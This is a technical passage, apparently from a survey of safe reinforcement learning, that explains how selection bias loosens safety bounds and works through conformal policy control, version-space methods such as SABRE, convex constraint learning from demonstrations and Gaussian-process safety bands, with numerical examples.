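Selection can invalidate the bound when each candidate policy has its own error estimate. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 cost classifiers with different settings, trains one policy against each, and tests all the classifiers on the same 300 labelled visits. Every classifier has a true missed-violation rate of 1.5%. Each has a 0.985³⁰⁰, or 1.1%, chance of showing no misses in the test, so on average about 11 of them will show none. The 3/n rule gives each of these an upper limit of 1%, which is below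 the true rate. This mistake would be rare for one classifier fixed in advance, but a developer who searches for a perfect score will make it almost every time if the classifiers' errors are unrelated.

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that selection itself creates the bias, so it remains even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

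Importance weighting has the same weakness even with a single classifier, because each policy weights the labelled visits differently. An optimiser with access to the weighted estimate may find a policy that avoids the exact actions labelled as violations but takes nearly identical unlabelled ones.

### The union bound over candidates

The simplest repair is to make each limit strict enough that all of them probably hold together. If there are K candidates and each limit fails with probability at most δ/K, the union bound ensures that the chance of any failure is at most δ. When a candidate shows no misses in n labels, its limit becomes

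ln(K/δ)/n

At 95% confidence with n labels, the limit is 3.0/n for one candidate classifier, 9.9/n for 1,000 and 16.8/n for a million. With 1,000 labels, testing 1,000 classifiers instead of one raises the limit from 0.3% to about 1%.

K must count every candidate the developer could have chosen, including those they discarded, and the list of candidates must not depend on the labels. This rules out applying the method to the same labels that trained a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln K is about 22 million. A limit of 1% would then require about 2.2 billion labels.

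Selecting among many policies can make a bound based on importance-weighted estimates much looser. In the three-region example, Cortes and colleagues' bound added 15.5 percentage points with 1,000 labels. With 1,000 candidate policies that have the same ratios, it adds 31 points, while the ratio bound stays at 3%.

The tail form falls between these cases because it uses one labelled estimate for all policies and a separate estimate of each policy's tail mass that needs no labels. The earlier calculation with 3,700 unlabelled responses gave a limit of 3.8%. If a developer draws that many responses from each of 1,000 candidate models and finds one with no ratio above 10, the limit on its tail mass rises from 0.1% to 0.29%, and the total limit rises to 4.0%.

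### A fresh test set

A developer can also choose the policy with one set of labels and compute the limit with another. The limit then doesn't depend on the number of candidates, because the second set played no part in the choice. The Seldonian safety test works this way.

If half of n labels go to the fresh set and it contains no misses, the limit is 3.0/(n/2), or 6.0/n. This is lower than the union bound's limit whenever there are more than 20 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the union bound gives 9.9/n, and reserving 31% of the labels is enough to get a lower limit.

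The test set stays fresh only while nobody uses it to make decisions. If the chosen candidate fails and the developer tries another on the same labels, the second test is no longer independent of the choice. The developer can still reuse the set for, say, up to ten attempts if they learn only whether each candidate passed and stop at the first pass. The test data then affect only where the sequence of candidates stops, so a union bound over ten attempts is enough and the limit is 5.3 divided by the size of the test set. This argument fails if the developer looks at the individual failures and trains against them.

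### Reusing test data with conservative testing

In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) train on their test data and try to correct for it. Their system attaches a safety classifier to an AI model and chooses the best action whose estimated probability of being unsafe is below a user-set threshold. To estimate that probability, they run the classifier on safety-labelled examples, called internal test data, and apply Bayes' rule with a user-supplied prior. They then update the classifier using gradients that depend on the same examples, so its score on them becomes too optimistic.

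Their correction, conservative testing, counts an unsafe example as a miss if any output within a distance ξ of the classifier's actual output would have led to the verdict "safe". For example, if a classifier misses 5 of 1,000 unsafe examples and its outputs for another 12 are within ξ of the boundary, the conservative miss rate is 1.7% instead of 0.5%.

The true rate is provably no higher than the conservative one if ξ is large enough and the internal test data are close enough to the inputs the system will receive. The required size of ξ depends on the quality of the data and on the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. In the experiments, ξ was 0.005 for one task and inversely proportional to the amount of test data for the other two. A developer who does not know the Lipschitz constant cannot check whether such a value is large enough.

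At similar performance, the system was up to 28 times safer than earlier methods in production planning, 140 times in simulated navigation and 3 times in text generation. The navigation task used 10 million internal test points and reached collision rates below 1 in 10,000. Two features limit what these results imply for real violations:

- In navigation, the test points came from agents trained beforehand. The proof therefore needs the final agent to visit similar states, which is the assumption that training tends to break.
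- In text generation, the "true" labels came from the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained. The guarantee covers agreement with that model, and its own errors remain outside the bound.

Kim and colleagues also prove that the amount of test data needed to keep both kinds of classification error below a level α grows at most in proportion to α⁻ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the input. With ten dimensions, halving the error could take up to 1,024 times as much data. Using a fresh test set requires no Lipschitz constant, and the set's size does not depend on the dimension, so it is the safer choice when there are enough labels to set some aside.

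### Conformal risk control

Prinster and colleagues give a guarantee that covers the choice of policy. They start from conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2024), which tunes one setting of a system to keep its expected loss below a tolerance α.

Suppose there are n labelled losses and one future loss, and all orderings of the n + 1 are equally likely. The future loss is unknown, so the method assumes that it takes the largest possible value, B. A setting passes if

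(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

For a binary cost, B is 1. With 100 labels and a tolerance of 5%, a setting passes if it produces at most 4 violations.

The original proof requires that no loss rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Prinster and colleagues remove this requirement by searching from the safest setting towards riskier ones and stopping at the first that fails. Once a setting fails, they can't select a riskier one that would have passed by luck.

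Some selection bias remains after this search. The paper constructs an example with three possible losses, any of which may be the future one. In each case, the search picks a setting at which the future loss is at its maximum, and the expected loss is 1.5α. Guarantees for the method therefore need an extra term that measures how sensitive the chosen setting is to individual labels.

### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

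In policy control, the setting limits how far the new policy may move from a safe one. The agent sees a context, such as a prompt, and takes one action, such as a response. The procedure for the first update is:

1. Run the safe reference policy π₀, whose true violation rate is assumed to be at most α. Label its actions with the true cost, and keep some of these labels aside for calibration.
2. Train an optimised policy π₁ by any method, without using the calibration labels.
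3. For each candidate bound β, clip the likelihood ratio π₁/π₀ at β. The clipped policy chooses each action with probability proportional to min(π₁, βπ₀).
4. Starting with the smallest β, estimate each clipped policy's violation rate from the calibration labels. Stop at the first β that fails and keep the one before it.
5. Use rejection sampling to draw actions from the clipped policy.

The clipped policy is the safe policy when β is below the smallest likelihood ratio, and the optimised policy when β is above the largest.

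The estimate in step 4 gives each calibration action the weight w = (clipped policy's probability)/(safe policy's probability). The unseen action gets the largest possible weight, w_max, and the largest possible loss. A value of β passes if

(Σ wᵢ lᵢ + w_max B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

where lᵢ is the true cost of action i.

The three-region example illustrates the search if the regions are now three types of response. Suppose 1,000 calibration responses consist of 900 common, 90 uncommon and 10 rare ones. Ten are violations, of which 2 are common, 5 uncommon and 3 rare. The tolerance is 5%.

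| β | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Largest ratio after clipping | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 2.9 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 4.4 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 52% | 42% | 6% | 6.3 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 8.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10.0 | 6.3% |

The search stops at β = 8 and returns β = 6. The largest ratio is slightly above β at most settings, because clipping removes some probability and the rest must be scaled up to add to 1. A transfer inequality that uses this ratio needs the scaled value.

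The allowance for the unseen response matters most when labels are few. When the largest ratio is 10, it adds about 1 percentage point with 1,000 labels and about 9 with 100. With only 100 labels, the optimised policy therefore could not meet a 5% tolerance even if none of the labelled responses were violations.

Rejection sampling draws from the clipped policy without using its scaling factor, which is impractical to calculate when there are very many possible responses. The system draws a response from π₁, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), and draws again if it rejects it. At β = 6, the system accepts all common and uncommon responses and 60% of rare ones, so it keeps 96% of all draws. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from π₀ and accept with probability min(1, π₁/(βπ₀)).

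### The theorem and its stability term

Let s be the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration point is replaced by another. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected violation rate ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s

With α = 5% and B = 1, an average change of 1% raises the bound to 5.95%, and a change of 10% raises it to 14.5%.

The proof pools the calibration points and the future point without identifying which is the future one. If β were fixed, the weights would give the probability that each point is the future one, and the weighted average loss would be the expected violation rate. The allowance makes the chosen β at least as cautious as the value the search would return if the future loss were known. But the chosen β still depends on which point was left out, and s measures this dependence.

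A small s is enough because clipping makes the policy change smoothly with β. Raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1.01. This follows from the clipping formula, so the developer does not have to assume that the environment or the constraint is smooth.

In the example, replacing one of the three rare violations with a safe common response would raise the chosen β from 6 to 8, an increase of one third. Most replacements would leave β unchanged. When a few heavily weighted violations in the calibration set determine the choice of β, s may be large.

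### What the experiments found

The first experiment tested the safe-to-risky search on medical question answering. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered the questions, and GPT-4o had divided the answers into separate claims. The method set a confidence threshold for keeping a claim, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. This loss can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, because removing a true claim increases the share of the remaining claims that are false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below the target at every tolerance tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives. The experiment supports the search rule but not the clipping, because no policy changed.

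The second experiment applied the whole method to active learning, where an agent chooses which records to add to its training data. It used three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use, with an artificial rule that made some records infeasible. Conformal Policy Control kept the violation rate at the 20% target while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than without the constraint.

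The third experiment optimised sequences that imitate the structure of biological molecules. Each sequence had 32 positions, with 32 possible tokens at each. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed the changes. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%, while the method held it near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, the final results were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

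A further test in the appendix used a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% tolerance. The controlled method stayed well below this tolerance at three sampling temperatures, and the standard method exceeded it at all three.

Most safety applications need much tighter tolerances than these. For a tolerance of 0.1% and a largest ratio of 10, the allowance for the unseen point alone requires about 10,000 calibration labels, even if none of them records a violation.

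### An average guarantee and a confident one

The theorem bounds the violation rate averaged over possible calibration sets as well as contexts, so it does not ensure that the policy chosen from one particular set is within the tolerance. For example, the average is 5% if 19 out of 20 calibration sets lead to a policy with no violations and the other leads to a policy that always violates the constraint.

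Markov's inequality converts the limit on the average into one that holds with 95% confidence, but the new limit is 20 times higher. A tolerance of 5% becomes a limit of 100%, which every policy meets.

The ratio bound gives a more useful confidence limit from the same labels. In the example, 10 violations in 1,000 labels give a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on the safe policy's violation rate. At β = 6 the largest ratio is 6.25, so the new policy's limit is about 10.6%. The bound holds for every β at once and needs no stability term. A developer who wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit would have to choose β = 2 instead of 6.

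### Conditions for using the method

The theorem assumes exact weights. After several rounds of updates, the calibration data come from several policies, each of which may depend on earlier data, so the exact weights require a sum over all orderings of the data. Even 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Prinster and colleagues replace the past policies with a single mixture and estimate w_max by the largest weight in a sample. The true maximum may be larger, so the allowance can be too small. At the first update, if all calibration data come independently from the safe policy, the weights are just likelihood ratios, and only w_max and the scaling factor may need estimation.

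The distribution of contexts must also stay the same. If users start sending different prompts after deployment, the likelihood ratio of the responses does not correct for the change, and the developer may have to collect new calibration data.

Finally, the calibration labels must record true violations. This is the method's main difference from the bounds built on classifier error. The cost classifier can help train π₁, but the theorem does not depend on its errors, because the method measures the true cost on the safe policy's actions and reweights it. A better classifier still helps indirectly, since a π₁ with fewer violations will pass at a larger β. Calibrating on the classifier's predictions would require fewer true labels, but the bound would again depend on the classifier's missed-violation rate.

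### Trajectory ratios for sequential tasks

In Conformal Policy Control, each round is a policy update, and contexts do not depend on the agent's earlier actions within a task. In a task with many steps, weighting each step only by its own action ratio would not account for how a new policy changes the states the agent visits.

One solution is to treat a whole episode as a single action. The starting state is the context, and the loss is 1 if the episode contains any violation. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves

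trajectory ratio = product over t of π₁(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

A developer can therefore calculate the ratio without a model of the environment, and the result directly bounds the share of bad episodes.

Per-step ratios compound, so a ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 steps gives a trajectory ratio of about 131. With 1,000 calibration episodes, the allowance for one unseen episode of that weight is 131/1,131, or 11.6%, before counting any observed violations. If every step has the same limit, that limit can be at most 1.023 to keep the trajectory ratio at or below 10 over 100 steps.

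Clipping the ratio of the whole episode is less restrictive, because a large ratio at one step can offset a small one elsewhere. But rejection sampling then requires the complete episode before accepting it. This is possible for text that nobody has read yet or a plan in an accurate simulator, but not for a robot acting in the real world, because it can't undo the steps it has already carried out.

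### Bounding the shift between successive controllers

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) avoids likelihood ratios by limiting how much a change of controller can increase the error of a learned model of the system's movement. The controllers use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive in the safe states. At each moment, the controller changes a desired action only as much as needed to stop h from falling too quickly. It adds a margin r because the learned model may be wrong.

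Setting the margin r from model errors recorded under an existing controller is circular, because the margin changes the controller, and the new controller may visit states or take actions where the model is worse. The obvious method, taking a high percentile of the largest error in each run, has this problem.

The paper gives an example in which the margin causes the failure. The state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which pushes x upwards, and every run is safe. Over runs of length 2, the 90th percentile of the largest model error is about 1.34. With 1.34 as the margin, the new controller applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x near the limit. The model predicts that this input pushes x strongly upwards, but it actually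 drives x below zero. The new controller leaves the safe set with probability 1, and its model error is always above the margin.

Their remedy is to update the margin in episodes, each consisting of many runs with one controller. Let q be the chosen percentile of the model error under the current margin r. If changing the margin to r′ can raise the error in any run by at most κ|r′ − r|, the next margin is safe to use when

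r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is below r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) otherwise. With r = 1, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the next margin is 0.84, which is 0.04 more than q to cover the shift caused by the update.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the next controller keeps the system safe throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. Unlike the average guarantee, this one applies to the specific controller the developer obtained, but it requires more data. To allow for sampling error, the method reduces α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) before choosing the percentile. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, the reduction is 3.9 percentage points, so α = 5% requires roughly the 99th percentile of the errors. At the same δ, α = 1% requires about 15,000 runs. The confidence level also applies to each update separately,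 so ten updates need δ = 0.5% each for all ten guarantees to hold with 95% confidence.

The initial controller does not have to be safe. If κ is below 1/3, the margins approach a value equal to the error percentile of the controller that uses it. How close they get depends on how accurately each episode estimates its percentile.

The critical assumption is the value of κ, which depends on how sharply the true system, the model and the controller respond to small changes. The true system is unknown. The part of κ describing how differences build up over a run grows exponentially with the run's length, so long runs can easily push it above 1. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating that part from calibration data, but this lowers the confidence of the guarantee.

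The method suits deterministic controllers, for which likelihood ratios are useless because the ratio is infinite wherever two controllers choose different actions, even if those actions are very close. The method does not transfer directly to a binary cost classifier. A small change in a trajectory changes a model error only slightly, but it can turn a safe run into a missed violation, and then no small κ exists. Applying the method to a learned constraint would require a graded measure of safety, such as the distance to a limit, and a bound on how far the learned measure differs from the true one.

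## Using every constraint consistent with the labels

The bounds so far start from the average error of one classifier, so they have to account for how training changes which states the agent visits. An alternative is to keep every constraint function that fits the labels and permit only behaviour that all of them classify as safe. If the true constraint is among those functions, the agent never violates it, whichever states the policy visits.

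In the speed example, speeds above 0.60 are unsafe. Suppose the labels mark speeds up to 0.58 as safe and speeds from 0.70 as unsafe, and the developer knows that the true rule is a single upper limit. Any limit between 0.58 and 0.70 fits the labels. A classifier trained on them might put the limit halfway, at 0.64, and a policy trained against that classifier would violate the constraint at every step. If a speed must be safe under every limit that fits the labels, the fastest permitted speed is 0.58, and a policy held at that speed never violates the constraint.

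This rule is a cost classifier that flags anything at least one function that fits the labels classifies as unsafe. All its errors are false alarms, so its missed-violation rate is zero for every policy. The guarantee therefore needs no density ratio and no correction for the number of policies the developer compared.

### Version spaces

Bennett and colleagues turn the rule into a learning algorithm called SABRE (Safe Binary-feedback Reinforcement Learning). Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll down the stairs. The robot acts in episodes of H steps. Between episodes it can ask a labeller, such as its owner, whether an action would be safe in a state it has already observed. Because it can ask before taking the action, it can learn which actions are unsafe without causing a violation.

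Let F be the class of candidate safety functions and D the labelled data. The version space is the set of candidates that fit every label:

V(D) = {f in F : f(s, a) equals the label of (s, a) for every labelled pair in D}

The region of disagreement for an action contains the states where at least two functions in the version space assign opposite labels to that action. If the action is the choice of speed, the version space in the example is the set of limits from 0.58 to 0.70, and the functions differ on the speeds in between.

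SABRE lets the agent take an action only if all functions in V(D) classify it as safe. Otherwise the agent follows a fallback policy that the developer already knows to be safe, such as standing still. This rule never causes a violation. The true function belongs to F by assumption, and it fits all the labels because the labels come from it, so it is always in V(D). Anything that all functions in V(D) classify as safe is therefore safe. The guarantee holds with certainty, both during training and for the final policy.

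### The two loops of SABRE

An agent that simply pursued reward, and asked about disputed actions as it met them, would be equally safe. But it might rarely visit the states where a label would permit better behaviour, and Bennett and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee how fast its region of disagreement would shrink. SABRE seeks out those states deliberately:

1. Fix the set of policies that all functions in the current version space classify as safe, together with the fallback policy.
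2. Within this set, train a policy whose only reward comes from reaching states with a disputed action.
3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes and label every disputed action in the states it visited.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. This is the inner loop.
5. Return to step 1 with the smaller version space, which permits more policies. This outer loop runs H times.
6. Train a policy on the real reward within the final set.

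The outer loop runs H times because the agent learns which actions are safe one time step per round. All policies share the same distribution of starting states, so the first round resolves nearly all disagreement about which first actions are safe. The agent can then safely reach new second-step states, and the next round resolves the disagreement about actions in those states.

The remaining disputes limit how much reward the agent can lose. Let U be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a state with a disputed action during an episode. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, then

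loss relative to the best safe policy ≤ optimisation error + H · U

The proof changes the best safe policy to follow the fallback policy in every state with a disputed action. SABRE permits the changed policy, which acts exactly like the original until it meets such a state. The probability of meeting one is at most U, and an episode can lose at most H in reward, so the expected loss from remaining disputes is at most UH. With H = 200 and U = 0.1%, that is 0.2 out of a possible 200.

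The main theorem gives the number of episodes and labels needed to bring the total loss below ε with high probability. Ignoring constants and most logarithms, the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, while the number of labels grows as H² ln(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore requires at least ten times as many episodes but only about 1.5 times as many labels.

Both counts also depend on three properties of the problem:

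- **The VC dimension of F** is the largest number of points that functions in F can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a single upper limit.
- **The disagreement coefficient** compares the size of the region of disagreement with the error of the functions still in play. In the speed example, limits within a distance r of the true one disagree over a strip 2r wide, so the coefficient is 2.
- **The policy-cover dimension** is the number of policies whose visits together cover those of any safe policy. In a finite environment it is at most the number of states.

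The guarantee on reward can still require many episodes. For a finite environment and one standard learning algorithm, the paper's bound on the number of episodes grows with the eighth power of the episode length H, so doubling H multiplies the bound by 256.

In a small simulation with five-step episodes and four actions, SABRE found a near-optimal policy within 7,000 episodes and took no unsafe actions. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The environment had a low-reward path on which the agent learned about safety quickly and a high-reward path on which it learned slowly, so exploring for reward alone would have been inefficient. An ordinary learning algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. The simulation was designed so that the true rule belonged to the assumed class, so it does not test that assumption.

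### Why numeric labels leave less doubt

Bennett and colleagues use yes-or-no labels because people can give them more easily. Chirra and colleagues also use them but fit a single cost function instead of keeping a set. However, a "safe" label does not indicate how close the danger is.

Suppose a sensor instead reports a safety margin, which equals 0.60 minus the speed. Engineers take 50 readings at speed 0.30 and 50 at 0.50, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. They know that the margin falls in a straight line, so they fit one. The half-width of the 95% confidence band at speed v is

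1.96 × 0.05 × √(1/100 + (v − 0.40)²)

If the fitted line is close to the true one, the margin reaches zero somewhere between 0.58 and 0.62 with 95% confidence, even though nobody has tried a speed above 0.50. A hundred yes-or-no labels at the same two speeds would all be "safe" and wouldn't show whether any speed above 0.50 is safe.

This precision depends on the assumption that the margin falls in a straight line. If it falls faster above 0.50, the band is wrong, and we couldn't detect the error from any of the readings.

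### Gaussian-process bands

A Gaussian process replaces the straight line with a weaker assumption, that the margin changes smoothly. A kernel k(z, z′) states how similar the values at two points should be. One common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, is exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Given readings y with noise of standard deviation σ, and a prior guess of zero, the estimate m and its uncertainty s at a new point z are

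m(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here K holds the similarities between the measured points, and k(z) holds their similarities to z. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a standard result that gives a band of m(z) ± β s(z). For a single unknown function, it contains the true values at all points at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

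Γ measures how much information the readings could provide about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which is large when the function takes large values or changes sharply. The developer has to know B in advance.

The choice of B strongly affects which points a developer can certify as safe. With exact readings, B can replace β. For a squared-exponential kernel and one exact reading that shows a margin of 0.5, the lower edge of the band stays above zero within 0.47 length scales of the reading if B = 1, but only within 0.25 length scales if B = 2. A developer who assumes B = 1 when the true value is 2 may therefore certify unsafe points.

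Far from the data, a squared-exponential kernel gives a band too wide to certify anything, while a straight line still makes useful predictions. Both models need a numeric quantity such as a temperature or a distance. A binary cost jumps from 0 to 1, which no function with a finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel can do. Bennett and colleagues add that the methods built on smooth numeric feedback assume deterministic transitions.

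### Convex safe sets from demonstrations

Sometimes the only data are examples of acceptable behaviour. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider drivers who have different destinations and preferences but obey the same rules. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), does not require information about what each driver was trying to achieve.

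CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or closeness to other cars, with unknown weights. A policy's feature totals are the expected discounted sums of these features over a run, and its expected discounted cost is the sum of these totals with the same weights. Each demonstrator's feature totals form a point, and CoCoRL permits any policy whose point lies in the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

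The proof uses only linearity. A point in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrators' points, so its cost is the same weighted average of their costs. If every demonstrator's cost is within the limit, the average is too. This works for any number of constraints, and the method does not need to find the weights or the limits.

For example, suppose one driver is above the speed limit 10% of the time and never drives too close to another car, while a second never speeds but is too close 10% of the time. A policy that does each 5% of the time is halfway between them and therefore safe. A policy that does each 8% of the time is outside the hull, and a rule limiting the sum of the two to 10% would allow both drivers but forbid this policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, for any policy outside the hull, some constraint allows all the demonstrations but forbids that policy.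 The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that a developer can guarantee is safe from safe examples alone, and it plays the same role as the set of policies SABRE permits.

For a binary cost, the guarantee means that the new policy's violation rate is no higher than the worst demonstrator's, but violations can still happen. The linearity assumption is not restrictive in a finite environment, because the features can be the discounted visits to each state-action pair. In a continuous environment, the developer has to choose features that capture the real rule.

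In practice the feature totals come from a finite number of runs. The finite-sample theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no cost exceeds its limit by more than ε if each of k demonstrators supplies more than

d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs, where d is the number of features and n the number of constraints. The proof leaves out the squares that McDiarmid's inequality requires. For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a corrected requirement of

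ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, one constraint, 200 demonstrators and 95% confidence, keeping the error in the violation rate to one percentage point takes about 41,000 runs per demonstrator. The printed formula gives about 4,100 for ten features. Both figures are far more than the single drive a person may supply.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in grid worlds and a simulated road junction. In the grid worlds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. Imitation, which replays the best demonstrated policy, did equally well until the researchers removed the random movements from the environment. It then became unsafe because the same actions led to different feature totals. CoCoRL stayed safe because it constrains the totals themselves.

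Methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations produced unsafe policies in both settings. To see why they can fail, suppose there are two actions and the constraints allow each at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each action with probability one half. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, but then always taking the first action is also optimal.

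### Narrowing the set with rewards and confidence levels

The convex hull can be restrictive. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that it makes the agent replay earlier behaviour, which may earn very little reward on a new task. This objection is most accurate when the features describe every state-action pair, because with a few broad features, many different policies have the same feature totals.

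The paper's method assumes that the developer knows each expert's reward. If an expert passed up a more rewarding course of action, a constraint probably forbade it. The method discards every candidate constraint that an expert violates. From the remaining candidates, called the version space, it selects the one that best separates the experts from policies that earn more reward.

Data from one task can support a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do. In a maze experiment with ten tasks, the agent had to infer where the walls were. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while a network trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze.

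Kim, Swamy and colleagues give two conditions under which the learned constraint transfers to new tasks. The geometric condition requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. These policies must all be optimal, lie exactly at the constraint's limit and provide independent information. A grid with 100 cells and four moves would need 400 such experts.

The statistical condition is weaker. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the agent's average violation on new tasks exceeds the experts' by only a small amount once the number of training tasks reaches the order of

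ln(|F|/δ) · (2T)²/ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints and T the length of an episode. With 1,000 candidates, 100 steps, δ = 5% and an allowed error ε of one violation per episode, this is about 400,000 tasks. The guarantee also concerns the average task, so violations can be frequent on some. This is the price of choosing one constraint instead of obeying all that fit.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how cautious the inferred constraint should be by setting a confidence level λ. The inferred constraint is meant to be at least as strict as the true one with confidence λ. For each run, a network outputs a beta distribution over the share of people who would judge the run safe. Instead of the mean, the method uses the value that the share exceeds with probability λ.

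This makes the constraint stricter when evidence is scarce. If the equivalent of nine expert runs support a behaviour and none count against it, the mean is 91%, but the cautious value at λ = 90% is 79%. With 99 supporting runs, the figures are 99% and 98%.

The evidence for the stated confidence is mainly experimental. At λ = 70%, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% in four of the five simulated robot tasks, all except Biased Pendulum. But that share doesn't measure λ, because a constraint that is slightly too lax may lead to a violation in every run. A direct test of λ would be to learn constraints from many separate datasets and count how many are at least as strict as the true one.

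### Pessimism about the dynamics

Some recent methods apply the same worst-case reasoning to a different unknown, the way the environment responds to actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* samples dynamics functions from a set bounded by Gaussian-process bands, and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within a tightened limit under every sampled function. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics.

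For four state variables and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 8,900 samples when B = 2 and at least 200 million when B = 3. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice. In two simulated balancing tasks, their method stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model, a single best guess, exceeded it.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that avoids searching for the worst dynamics. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. Before each action, it adds the cost incurred so far to a discounted, pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the agent may take an action whose estimate is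 5 but not one whose estimate is 7. On a real remote-controlled car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the budget.

The theorems in both papers assume the cost is known, so a learned classifier's missed violations still have to be added to the bound, as with Constrained Policy Optimization. SOOPER's theorem also requires the cost to change gradually, at a known maximum rate, which rules out a verdict that jumps from 0 to 1. Wendl and colleagues learn the cost in their practical version, but the theorem does not cover the resulting error.

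A developer who knows neither the cost nor the dynamics would need a set of possible costs and a set of possible dynamics. A policy would then have to be safe under every combination of the two, and the probabilities that each set omits the true one would add up.

### When the class is wrong

Bennett and colleagues describe assuming that the true rule belongs to F as a major limitation. Suppose the machine in the speed example also vibrates dangerously between 0.30 and 0.32, but the developer still considers only upper limits. If 0.25, 0.40 and 0.58 are labeled "safe", every upper limit that fits the labels permits 0.31. If a new task rewards that speed, the policy may violate the constraint at every step.

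A label inside the dangerous strip would expose the mistake, because no upper limit would then fit the labels and the version space would be empty. A hundred labels at random speeds miss a strip of this width with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. SABRE is even less likely to find it, because it requests labels only where the remaining functions disagree. Once they all permit 0.31, it never requests a label at that speed again. This rule saves labels but prevents SABRE from checking its main assumption. Labeling a random sample from the permitted region would provide that check.

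A wrong label can have the same effect. If someone mistakenly labels 0.62 as safe, the version space becomes the limits from 0.62 to 0.70, and the policy moves to 0.62. One fix is to keep every function that contradicts at most j labels, where j is the largest number of errors the developer considers plausible. In the example, the fastest permitted speed is then the (j + 1)th highest speed labelled safe.

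*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does not assume a class or parametric model for the constraint. It uses human stop signals to construct a set that covers the robot's unsafe states to a guaranteed degree. But as with other conformal methods, the coverage can fall if a new policy reaches unsafe states unlike those in the data.

### How large the set becomes for a neural network

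A richer class of constraints is more likely to contain the true rule, but it allows the policy to do less. Suppose labellers mark 15 evenly spaced speeds from 0.02 to 0.58 as safe, and the lowest speed they mark as unsafe is 0.70.

| Rules considered | Speeds that every fitting rule permits |
|---|---|
| One upper limit | 0 to 0.58 |
| One safe interval | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| Up to two safe intervals | only the 15 labelled speeds |
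| Any rule | only the 15 labelled speeds |
| Any rule whose unsafe stretches are at least 0.05 wide | 0 to 0.58 |

Allowing a second interval makes the set useless, because an unsafe gap could lie between any two neighbouring labels. A large neural network can fit almost any pattern of labels, so its version space resembles the one we would get by allowing every possible rule. For nearly every unlabelled action, some setting of the weights fits all the data and classifies the action as unsafe. The agent can then do little but follow its fallback policy.

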